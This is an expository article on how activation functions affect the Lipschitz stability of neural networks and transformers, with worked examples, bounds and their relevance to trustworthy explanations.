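# Stability of deep neural networks under different activation functions, and its bearing on interpretability

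## Networks, activation functions, perturbations and explanations

A deep neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a score for each of several classes. Each of its layers computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Stability theory studies how far the output can move when the input, the weights or the training changes a little. Interpretability is the study of how a network arrives at its output. Explanations of the output are also computed from the network, so they too may change a great deal after a small change to the input, the weights or the training.

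*Integral Signatures of Activation Functions* (Mali, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes activation functions as governing both what a network can express and how stable it is, and adds that comparisons between them remain largely heuristic. A stability theorem allows a numerical comparison instead, but it requires some assumptions. The definitions below mostly follow *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of such theorems.

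### A network, layer by layer

Let $h^{(0)} = x$ be the input, a list of numbers. Layer $\ell$ computes

$$z^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \phi\big(z^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where the matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights, the vector $b^{(\ell)}$ holds constants (the biases), and $\phi$ is the activation function. Each entry of $h^{(\ell)}$ is one unit. The last layer usually omits $\phi$, and its entries are the scores. Because numbers flow only from input to output, this is a feedforward network. A convolutional layer, common in image models, fits the same scheme with a matrix whose entries repeat.

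The function $\phi$ must be nonlinear. Ye (2026) points out in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* that if it were linear, the whole network would reduce to a single layer. Two linear layers, for example, give $W^{(2)}(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}) + b^{(2)}$, which is one matrix times $x$ plus a constant. In nearly all networks $\phi$ acts on each unit separately, though a few activation functions, such as GroupSort, sort the values within small groups of units.

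A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two hidden units, two class scores and no biases:

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network's activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input $(2, 1)$, the weighted sums are 3 and 1, ReLU leaves both unchanged, and the scores are 6 and 1, so the network predicts the first class. For the input $(0, -1)$, the sums are $-1$ and 1, ReLU sets the first to zero, and the scores are 0 and 1, so the network predicts the second class.

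### The activation functions in use

| Name | Formula | Value at $-1$ | Value at $1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, x)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU ($\alpha = 0.01$) | $x$ if $x > 0$, otherwise $\alpha x$ | −0.01 | 1 |
| Absolute value | $\lvert x \rvert$ | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Tanh | $(e^x - e^{-x})/(e^x + e^{-x})$ | −0.762 | 0.762 |
| Softplus | $\log(1+e^x)$ | 0.313 | 1.313 |
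| ELU ($\alpha = 1$) | $x$ if $x > 0$, otherwise $\alpha(e^x - 1)$ | −0.632 | 1 |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution | −0.159 | 0.841 |
| SiLU (Swish) | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | −0.269 | 0.731 |

ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value have a kink at zero, where the slope jumps. The other functions have no kink, at least for the parameter values in the table.

ReLU remains one of the most common activation functions, according to *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025). Leaky ReLU has a small slope for negative inputs and is used in graph attention networks and in the discriminators of generative adversarial networks. The absolute value is rare in practice but convenient in proofs. *Stability of Accuracy for the Training of DNNs* (Shmalo, 2022) first proves its theorem for the absolute value, then extends the result to leaky ReLU.

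Sigmoid now serves mainly as a last step where the output must lie between 0 and 1, and tanh as a gate in recurrent networks. Both flatten out far from zero, and Ye identifies the resulting loss of gradient as an obstacle to training. He also reports that ELU is common in deep networks and appears more stable during training than ReLU, though it takes more computation. "Stable" here means that training proceeds smoothly, whereas output stability means that a small perturbation changes the output only by a small, bounded amount.

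Softplus is useful where a network must output a positive number, such as a variance, and as a smooth substitute for ReLU. *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025) lists a version with a sharpness parameter $\beta$, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta x})$. Raising $\beta$ brings the curve arbitrarily close to ReLU. At $x = 0$, where ReLU gives 0, softplus gives 0.693 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.069 for $\beta = 10$.

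GELU and SiLU belong above all to language models. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) traces the succession from ReLU in the original transformer, the architecture behind most language models, through GELU in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, to a construction named SwiGLU. Google's Gemma 3 still uses an approximate GELU, as *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. SiLU mostly occurs inside SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) calls the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication and $x$ as a row vector, the SwiGLU block is

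$$\big(x W_{\text{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(x W_{\text{gate}})\big) W_{\text{down}}.$$

SwiGLU multiplies two factors that both depend on the input, so its output can grow like the square of the input, and its slope has no upper bound. The slope of squared ReLU, $\max(0,x)^2$, which Nvidia's Nemotron-3 architecture uses, is also unbounded. A theorem that assumes a bounded slope covers neither function unless something else, such as a normalisation step before the block, keeps the inputs within limits. Designers choose between the two for reasons other than slope. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared them in one family of language models and found that SwiGLU had a lower training loss, by a gap that grew to 1%, but ran up to 5% slower.

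### Measuring a change

A perturbation is a small change to the input or to the weights, and a norm measures its size. The $p$-norm of a vector $z$ is $\|z\|_p = (\sum_i |z_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and the maximum norm $\|z\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry. The vector $(3, 4)$ has 1-norm 7, 2-norm 5 and maximum norm 4. These norms can differ much more in high dimensions. If each of an image's 10,000 pixel values changes by 0.01, the change has maximum norm 0.01, 2-norm 1 and 1-norm 100. A bound on perturbation size therefore means little unless the norm is specified. Below, the norm is the 2-norm, or ordinary length, unless stated otherwise.

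The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the small network, $W^{(2)}$ doubles the vector $(1,0)$ and stretches no vector by a larger factor, so its spectral norm is 2. $W^{(1)}$ stretches every vector by the same factor, so its spectral norm is that factor, $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

The gradient of a score is the vector of its slopes with respect to each input. Near $(2,1)$ the first score equals $2(x_1 + x_2)$, so its gradient is $(2,2)$. Software computes gradients backwards from the output. As *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) explains, it multiplies the backward signal for each unit by the activation function's slope $\phi'(z)$ at that unit's weighted sum $z$. For ReLU this slope is 1 or 0. At $(0,-1)$ the first hidden unit is off, so the slope is 0 and the first score has gradient $(0,0)$.

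A Lipschitz constant turns slopes into a guarantee about finite changes. It is the smallest $L$ such that

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le L\,\|u - v\|$$

for all inputs $u$ and $v$ (global), or for all $u$ and $v$ in some region (local). When $f$ is a single differentiable score on a convex domain, $L$ equals the largest gradient norm that occurs there. With several scores, the matrix of all their slopes takes the gradient's place and its spectral norm takes the place of the length. At a ReLU kink no single slope exists, and Luo and colleagues use the Clarke sub-differential, which admits every value between the slopes on either side, here 0 to 1.

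The small network has global Lipschitz constant $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. Moving the input from $(2,1)$ to $(2.1, 1.1)$, a distance of 0.141, raises the first score by 0.4 and leaves the second unchanged, which is the largest change the constant permits. The local constant is only 1.41 around $(0,-1)$ and 0 around $(-1,0)$, where both hidden units are off. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) use "local" more narrowly in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, where they fix one of the two inputs being compared at the point of interest and let only the other vary.

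Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves, and its largest value is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The function $3x^2$ has gradient $6x$ and curvature 6. Softplus with sharpness $\beta$ has curvature at most $\beta/4$, which is 0.25 for $\beta = 1$ and 2.5 for $\beta = 10$. ReLU's gradient jumps at the kink, so its curvature has no finite bound, although ReLU itself has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

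The margin is the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score. At $(2,1)$ the scores are 6 and 1, so the margin is 5. At $(0,-1)$ the margin is 1.

### Four questions to ask of a stability theorem

Two theorems can both promise stability and have no consequence in common. A reader can sort them by asking four things.

1. What changes? Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, list the input, the structure of the features (a duplicated measurement, for instance), the model's parameters, and the process that generates the data.
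2. What must stay nearly the same? It may be the scores, the predicted class, the accuracy over a whole data set, or an explanation.
3. For which networks does the result hold? Some theorems cover all networks of a given form and others only networks with random weights. A theorem about trained networks usually adds a condition that somebody has to check.
4. For which inputs does it hold? The answer may be all of them, those within a set distance of a given input, or those that the data distribution makes likely.

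The basic bound in the review by Luo and colleagues limits how much a network's scores can change when its input changes. It holds at every input for every feedforward network whose activation functions have slopes of at most 1. Shmalo instead studies continued training, and guarantees that a classifier's accuracy will not drop if the data meet a certain condition.

Stability can also be defined probabilistically. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, draw pairs of inputs from the data and require the Lipschitz inequality to hold with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ for pairs within a distance $r$ of each other. With $\alpha = 0.05$, up to one close pair in twenty may violate it. Sengupta and colleagues average over small, non-adversarial changes, meaning changes not chosen to do harm. Such an average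 can hide a rare, large change in the output. If 999 perturbations leave the output alone and one moves it by 100, the average movement is only 0.1.

Whether a theorem applies to transformers also depends on which inputs it covers. Luo and colleagues explain that the standard attention layer in transformers, which mixes information between positions in a text, has no global Lipschitz constant because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input and the length of the sequence. Its sensitivity can be bounded only over a limited range of inputs.

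### Kinds of explanation

An attribution assigns each part of the input a number that measures its influence on the output. Gradient attributions compute this number from the gradient of the score, sometimes after multiplying the gradient by the input (gradient times input) or averaging it along a path from a reference input (integrated gradients). For the first score at $(2,1)$, the plain gradient is $(2,2)$, which assigns equal influence to both inputs.

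Other attribution methods remove or vary parts of the input and record how the output changes, so they need only query access to the network. The simplest method sets one input to zero and measures the drop in the score. SHAP averages these drops over all subsets of the other inputs, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many varied copies of the input. At $(2,1)$, setting the first input to zero lowers the first score from 6 to 2, and setting the second to zero lowers it from 6 to 4, so removal gives $(4,2)$ where the gradient gave $(2,2)$. Both results are correct, but they differ because the gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while removal measures the effect of a large one.

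A third approach studies the network's internal features and circuits. An internal feature is a unit, or a direction in the space of a layer's values, that researchers interpret as representing a concept. A circuit is a set of these features, together with the weights connecting them, that carries out part of the computation. In the small network, the second hidden unit is nonzero exactly when $x_1 > x_2$, so one might label it "first input larger". The path from the inputs through that unit to the second score is a circuit.

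Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes, is separate from stability. A method that returned $(2,2)$ as the gradient of the first score for every input would be completely stable, but it would be wrong around $(0,-1)$, where that gradient is zero.

### The claim about trust

Stability bears on interpretability through the claim that a person should trust an explanation only if the output it explains is stable. Khan and colleagues give the example of two patients with the same symptoms, similar backgrounds and the same diagnosis. A clinician would expect a model's decision to rest on similar factors for both. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation valid at one input should stay roughly constant nearby, and that anyone who wants to use it to predict the model's behaviour on neighbouring inputs needs that constancy. According to the argument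 for the claim, if the output jumps between neighbouring inputs, no single explanation can fit them both. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes a milder claim, based on measurements, that networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 gave more stable and trustworthy explanations than standard networks.

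## Bounding the worst case from the slope of the activation function

If a trustworthy explanation requires a stable output, it matters how far the output can move. The product bound gives an upper limit from two numbers per layer, the spectral norm of the weight matrix and the largest slope of the activation function. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) brought this calculation into deep learning. It also introduced adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input chosen so that a network misclassifies it. The underlying rule for composed functions is older, and *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) credits it to a 1969 book on geometric measure theory.

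### The product bound and its proof

Pass two inputs $u$ and $v$ through the same feedforward network, and let $c_k$ be the largest absolute slope of the activation function in layer $k$. The claim is that after $\ell$ layers

$$\big\|h^{(\ell)}(u) - h^{(\ell)}(v)\big\| \;\le\; \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{\ell} c_k\,\|W^{(k)}\|_2\Big)\,\|u - v\|.$$

The proof is by induction. For $\ell = 0$ the product is empty and the two sides are equal. Suppose the claim holds for layer $\ell - 1$. The weighted sums in layer $\ell$ then differ by

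$$z^{(\ell)}(u) - z^{(\ell)}(v) = W^{(\ell)}\big(h^{(\ell-1)}(u) - h^{(\ell-1)}(v)\big).$$

The biases cancel in the difference. If both inputs are multiplied by the same weight matrix, then by the definition of the spectral norm, this step multiplies the length of the difference by at most $\|W^{(\ell)}\|_2$.

The next step assumes that the activation function acts on each unit separately, that it is continuous, and that its slope never exceeds $c_\ell$ in absolute value. The mean value theorem then gives $|\phi(s) - \phi(t)| \le c_\ell |s - t|$ for any $s$ and $t$. If $\phi$ has a kink between them, as ReLU does when they have opposite signs, the same bound follows from applying the theorem on each side of the kink and adding the results. Squaring this inequality and summing over the units shows that the activation function multiplies the length of the difference by at most $c_\ell$. Multiplying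 the two factors by the bound for layer $\ell - 1$ completes the induction. A last layer without an activation function has $c_L = 1$.

The bound requires $\phi$ to be continuous, which is easy to overlook. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero has slope 0 everywhere except at the jump. A program that looks for the largest derivative at sampled points would report $c = 0$, when the correct value is infinite, and would certify as stable a network whose output can jump. The bound can still hold when $\phi$ does not act on each unit separately. GroupSort, for example, sorts units together, but sorting two lists never increases the distance between them, so $c = 1$.

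The proof uses the 2-norm for both input and output, but it works for any other $p$-norm with the matching matrix norm. Kim and colleagues note that the matrix norm for the maximum norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights.

In the small ReLU network with spectral norms $\sqrt 2$ and 2, the bound is $2\sqrt 2 \approx 2.83$, which is also the true constant. But rescaling the weights can change the bound without changing the function. Multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function the same, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10t) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$. The spectral norms become 14.1 and 1, so the bound rises fivefold while the true constant stays at 2.83. Two networks with different product bounds may therefore be equally stable.

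Underestimating a layer's spectral norm can also make the bound false. A convolutional layer's spectral norm is that of the large matrix that repeats the filter's weights at every position, and it can exceed the norm of the small filter. For example, a filter that adds three neighbouring values has weights $(1,1,1)$, a vector of length 1.73. It triples a constant signal that wraps round at the ends, so the layer's spectral norm is 3. Software usually estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a strict guarantee has to allow for the remaining error.

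### Largest and smallest slopes

The slopes below come mainly from Luo and colleagues and from *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025), which lists the activation functions in the PyTorch library. For some functions, the slope approaches the value shown but never reaches it.

| Activation function | Smallest slope | Largest slope | Where the slope is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
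| Step function | 0 | infinite | at the jump |
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | $x > 0$ |
| Leaky ReLU ($\alpha = 0.01$) | 0.01 | 1 | $x > 0$ |
| Tanh | 0 | 1 | $x = 0$ |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 0.25 | $x = 0$ |
| Softplus | 0 | 1 | as $x$ grows |
| ELU ($\alpha = 1$) | 0 | 1 | $x \ge 0$ |
| GELU | −0.129 | 1.129 | $x = \sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ |
| SiLU | −0.100 | 1.100 | $x \approx 2.40$ |
| Hardswish | −0.5 | 1.5 | $x = 3$ |

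The slope of GELU, $x\,\Phi(x)$, is $g(x) = \Phi(x) + x\,\Phi'(x)$, and the derivative of $g$ is $\Phi'(x)(2 - x^2)$. This changes sign only at $\pm\sqrt 2$, so $g$ peaks at $\sqrt 2$ with the value 1.129. Since $\Phi(-x) = 1 - \Phi(x)$, the slopes at opposite points satisfy $g(-x) = 1 - g(x)$, so the minimum is $1 - 1.129 = -0.129$. The same argument applies to SiLU because the sigmoid has the same symmetry. Hardswish approximates SiLU closely with simpler arithmetic, but its largest slope is 1.5 instead of 1.1, so replacing a function with a close approximation can raise the bound considerably.

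Published constants need checking, since Luo and colleagues correct two that earlier papers gave as 1. The sigmoid's slope is $\sigma(x)(1 - \sigma(x))$, so its constant is $\tfrac14$. The other constant is for softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1 by exponentiating each number and dividing by the total. Its matrix of slopes at weights $p$ is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. For a vector $v$ of length 1, $v^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)v$ is the variance of the entries of $v$ when they are drawn with probabilities $p$. Those entries differ by at most $\sqrt 2$, and a quantity confined to an interval of length $r$ has variance at most $r^2/4$. The constant is therefore $\tfrac12$, which two equal weights attain.

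The old values were valid upper limits but larger than necessary. A proof that uses 1 for the sigmoid is still correct, but its bound becomes too large by another factor of four with each layer. Juston and colleagues still list the sigmoid as 1. They also swap the exact formulas for GELU's two slopes, though the decimals beside them are correct.

Underestimating the activation function's Lipschitz constant invalidates the guarantee. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) puts GELU's constant at no more than 1.1, but it is about 1.129. Over 48 layers, this difference compounds to a factor of 3.5, so the network's output could change by as much as 3.5 times the certified bound.

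### The same weights with different activation functions

How far the product bound exceeds the truth also depends on the activation function. Write $a$ for the activation function and consider

$$f(x) = a(x) - a(-x).$$

This network has one input, two hidden units and one output. Each weight matrix has entries 1 and $-1$ and spectral norm $\sqrt 2$, so the product bound is $2c$, where $c$ is the largest absolute slope of $a$. The true constant is the largest absolute value of $a'(x) + a'(-x)$.

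| Activation function | $f(x)$ | Product bound | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $x$ | 2 | 1 |
| GELU | $x$ | 2.26 | 1 |
| SiLU | $x$ | 2.20 | 1 |
| Tanh | $2\tanh(x)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | $\tanh(x/2)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The bound assumes that both hidden units reach their largest slope at the same input. For tanh and the sigmoid, they do so at $x = 0$. With ReLU, one unit is off whenever the other is on. For GELU and SiLU, the slopes at $x$ and $-x$ add up to 1, so when one unit's slope is at its maximum, the other's is at its minimum. For the absolute value, the slopes at $x$ and $-x$ are opposite and cancel.

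The bound can also be tight for ReLU and loose for tanh. Adding a bias of 3 to both hidden units gives $f(x) = a(x+3) - a(3-x)$. The product bound does not depend on the biases, so it stays at 2 for both functions. Both ReLU units are on for every $x$ between $-3$ and 3, so the true constant is 2. The two tanh units are steepest at $x = -3$ and $x = 3$, too far apart for their steep slopes to add up, so the true constant falls to about 1.00. The bound is loose when it includes combinations of slopes that no input can produce, and the biases partly determine which combinations those are. Methods that track which slopes can occur together give smaller bounds.

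### How depth multiplies the slopes

In a deep network, even a maximum slope slightly above 1 matters. With 48 GELU layers, the slopes alone contribute a factor of $1.129^{48} \approx 340$ to the product bound. The factor is about 96 for SiLU and exactly 1 for ReLU.

A chain of 48 single units, each with weight 1 and bias 0.111, attains the factor for GELU. An input of 1.303 gives the first unit a weighted sum of 1.414, where GELU is steepest. GELU returns 1.303 there, so every later unit repeats the calculation, and the slope of the whole chain at that input is about 340. A ReLU chain with the same weights has a slope of at most 1 everywhere. In a large trained network, however, there may be no input that puts every layer at its steepest point at once.

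Ten sigmoid layers contribute a factor of $(1/4)^{10}$, about one millionth, to the bound. A trained sigmoid network can still be unstable, because training can enlarge the weights. For example, the identity $\tanh(x) = 2\sigma(2x) - 1$ lets us rewrite a tanh network as a sigmoid network that computes the same function, by doubling the weights on both sides of each activation function and adjusting the biases. With ten hidden layers, this multiplies the weights' contribution to the bound by $4^{10}$ and divides the slopes' contribution by the same factor, so the product bound does not change.

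The training data also set a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. If a network's output differs by $m$ between two inputs at distance $d$, its constant is at least $m/d$, whatever the activation function. Suppose a network with ten sigmoid layers learns to give scores of 0 and 1 to two inputs at distance 1. The spectral norms of its weight matrices must multiply to at least $4^{10}$, or about 1.05 million. A sigmoid network whose weights stay small is stable, but its output hardly depends on the input.

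A residual block uses a skip connection to add its input to the output of a smaller network, so it computes $x + r(x)$ and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of $r$. If $r$ has a constant of 1 in each of ten consecutive blocks, the bound for all ten is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Luo and colleagues prove a more general bound for any network without loops, which multiplies the constants along each path from input to output and adds the results over all paths. They also give a version that divides the network into groups at the points every path must cross, and describe it as significantly tighter. But if the constants of the groups are also computed by adding over paths, multiplying them gives the same total, so the grouped version is tighter only when another method gives a smaller constant for a group.

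### Attention has no global constant

The proof of the product bound assumed that both inputs meet the same matrix. In an attention layer they do not. Given vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each position in a text, a single attention head computes

$$y_i = \sum_{j} P_{ij}\, W_V x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices and $d$ is the length of the vectors $W_Q x_i$. The mixing weights $P_{ij}$ depend on the input through the products of positions inside the softmax, and they then multiply the input again.

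Kim and colleagues prove that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant in any $p$-norm, as long as its weights are nonzero. Their argument is clearest when every $x_i$ is a single number and all weights are 1. If $x_i = 0$, all products involving $x_i$ are 0, so position $i$ mixes all positions equally. The slope of $y_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is then

$$\frac{1}{N} + \text{the variance of } x_1, \dots, x_N,$$

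and the variance has no upper limit. For three positions with values 0, $s$ and $-s$, the slope is $(1 + 2s^2)/3$. This is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and about 6,700 for $s = 100$. With $s = 10$, moving the first value from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.76. The softmax itself is harmless here, with its constant of $\tfrac12$. The large values at the other positions make the products inside it change quickly, and then multiply the resulting weights.

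*Emergence via Phase Transitions* claims the opposite, that attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when the three weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1. The example with $s = 10$ meets that condition but has a slope of 67. The preprint cites Kim and colleagues for the full calculation, but they prove that no such constant exists on unbounded inputs.

One remedy is to change the attention layer. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product inside the softmax with the negative squared distance between $W_Q x_i$ and $W_K x_j$, and set $W_Q = W_K$. The new layer has a global Lipschitz constant that grows at most like $\sqrt N \log N$ in the 2-norm and $\log N$ in the maximum norm. In character-level language modelling with a fixed learning rate, models with standard attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while models with the new layer trained stably up to 18, the deepest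 that fitted on their hardware. The best test loss was 1.017 with standard attention and 1.008 with the new layer. A further version, which divides each attention layer by its bound so that its constant is at most 1, reached 1.029 but needed 16 layers. Other researchers train whole transformers under a Lipschitz constraint.

The other remedy is to restrict the inputs. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) shows that attention is Lipschitz on a bounded domain and suggests using the domain's diameter to control how sensitive the layer is. Later work gives explicit numbers. Castin and colleagues (2024) bound the constant for inputs within a ball of radius $R$ around zero by

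$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2\,\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2\,R^4(4N+1) + N},$$

where $A$ combines the query and key matrices and the factor $1/\sqrt d$. With both norms equal to 1 and 100 positions, the bound is 39 for $R = 1$ and about 3,500 for $R = 10$. An earlier formula by Hu and colleagues (2024), which Luo and colleagues also reproduce, gives 20,200 for $R = 1$ when every norm in it is 1.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound that depends on how a position divides its attention. Its main term contains the norm of the softmax's slope matrix at the actual weights. That norm is 0.5 when two positions share the attention equally, 0.02 when one of two positions receives 99% of it, and 0.01 when 100 positions share it evenly. The bound can grow faster with sequence length than that of Castin and colleagues, but on 5,000 ImageNet images and a large vision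 transformer with 196 positions, it was tighter than the earlier bounds in every head and layer. It limits the slope only at a given input, so covering a finite perturbation requires the largest value the bound takes between the original and perturbed inputs.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the lack of a global Lipschitz constant is not a significant limitation in practice, because a model can receive only finitely many inputs, which are therefore bounded. The premise holds for a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length. But every function on a finite set of points has a finite Lipschitz constant, even a step function, so the argument establishes very little. Kim and colleagues note that a finite constant may still be too large to be useful, and that the inputs to the second and later attention layers lie in ranges that depend on the weights of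 earlier layers. A usable guarantee needs an actual radius that bounds the inputs to each layer.

### Gated units and normalisation layers

SwiGLU shows the same difficulty more simply, because it multiplies two factors that both depend on the input. With a single input and all weights equal to 1, the block computes $x\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x^2\sigma(x)$, whose slope is close to $2x$ for large $x$ and so grows without bound. Using a sigmoid as the gate does not bound the slope either, because $x_1\sigma(x_2)$ has slope $x_1/4$ in $x_2$ at $x_2 = 0$, and $x_1$ can be arbitrarily large.

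If every input has length at most $R$, the product rule yields a bound. Changing the input by a small amount changes the product in two ways:

- The first factor changes by at most $\|W_{\text{up}}\|_2$ times the perturbation, while each entry of the second is at most $\|W_{\text{gate}}\|_2 R$ in size.
- The second factor changes by at most $1.1\,\|W_{\text{gate}}\|_2$ times the perturbation, while each entry of the first is at most $\|W_{\text{up}}\|_2 R$ in size.

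Adding these gives a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$2.1\,R\,\|W_{\text{up}}\|_2\,\|W_{\text{gate}}\|_2\,\|W_{\text{down}}\|_2.$$

For the single-input example with $R = 10$, this bound is 21, close to the actual slope of 20. The same reasoning gives a bound of $2R\,\|W^{(1)}\|_2^2\,\|W^{(2)}\|_2$ for a block with squared ReLU between two weight matrices.

In transformers, normalisation layers can supply the radius $R$. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's $d$ entries, divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant such as $10^{-5}$, and multiplies by learned gains. With gains of 1, the resulting vector has length at most $\sqrt d$, however long the original was. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) uses this to prove that a complete transformer layer has a finite Lipschitz constant if normalisation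 comes before both attention and the feedforward block. The theorem's constant for attention does not explicitly depend on the sequence length or the number of layers, but it does depend on the weight norms.

The normalisation layer adds another factor to the bound. Its slope is at most $1/\sqrt{\text{variance} + \varepsilon}$ when the gains are 1, so the layer shrinks perturbations when a vector's entries are widely spread and magnifies them when the entries are nearly equal. The worst case is $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or 316 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) quotes a formula that is larger by a factor of nearly $d$, the number of entries in the vector. For $d = 768$ it gives about 243,000, although 316 is enough in the 2-norm.

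Suppose a residual block normalises a vector of 768 entries and passes it through SwiGLU, with all gains and spectral norms equal to 1. The radius is $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, so SwiGLU contributes a factor of 58 and normalisation one of 316. With the skip connection, the block's bound is about 18,400. The bound for twelve such blocks is about $10^{51}$, even without attention. Normalisation is steepest where its output is near zero, which is where SwiGLU is flattest, but accounting for this only halves the factor for each block. If every normalisation layer received vectors with a variance of at least 1, its slope would be at most 1, but the product of the twelve slope limits would still be about $2 \times 10^{21}$. Normalisation makes the constant finite, but the product bound for a deep transformer is still far too large to rule out any change in its output.

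## Tightening a worst-case bound that is too loose to use

A bound tighter than the product bound has to account for how the layers' weights interact and which activation slopes can occur together at the same input. Existing methods can fully account for both only in small networks or over small regions of input.

### Why exact computation is hard

In a region where no ReLU unit switches on or off, a ReLU network is linear apart from a constant, and its matrix of slopes is

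$$W^{(L)} D^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)}.$$

Each $D^{(\ell)}$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of the network's Jacobian over all the on-off patterns that occur. With $n$ hidden units there are up to $2^n$ patterns, which is about a million for 20 units and about $10^{30}$ for 100.

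Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, choose a vector $\sigma$ with entries between 0 and 1 that maximises

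$$\sum_i (h_i \cdot \sigma)^2.$$

This expression is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every entry of $\sigma$ is 0 or 1. The proof uses a ReLU network whose first weight matrix has the $h_i$ as columns and whose second is a row of ones. When the network's units are in the on-off pattern $\sigma$, its gradient is $(h_1\cdot\sigma, \dots, h_n\cdot\sigma)$, and the squared length of that gradient equals the sum above. The proof takes the first matrix to be invertible, so every pattern occurs at some input. Computing the network's Lipschitz constant would therefore solve the original problem.

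For example, if $h_1 = (1,1)$ and $h_2 = (1,-1)$, the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. The squared norm of its gradient is 4 when both units are on and 2 when only one is, so the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt 4 = 2$.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so the constant may still be easy to compute for a particular network. But Luo and colleagues cite a result that even approximating it is hard in general under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

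### SeqLip and the size of the gap

Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip method lets every unit's slope take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of the input. The largest spectral norm that the matrix product can reach is then an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. A deep network has too many combinations of slopes to search, so SeqLip splits the product into one factor per activation layer. It writes each weight matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ preserve lengths and $\Sigma$ stretches along the axes. Each factor contains one activation layer and the neighbouring halves of the two weight matrices around it, and every middle matrix contributes $\Sigma^{1/2}$ to each of its two factors. SeqLip maximises the spectral norm of each factor separately and multiplies the results.

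The bound can be tightened when the direction in which one layer's output is most stretched differs from the direction the next layer stretches most. In an ideal case, with random directions, wide layers and one dominant direction per layer, each activation layer reduces the bound by a factor of about $\pi$. A network with ten weight matrices has nine activation layers between them, so the total reduction would be a factor of about $\pi^9$, or 30,000.

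Trained networks showed a much smaller gain. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, which were small enough that a grid search over inputs could closely approximate the true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
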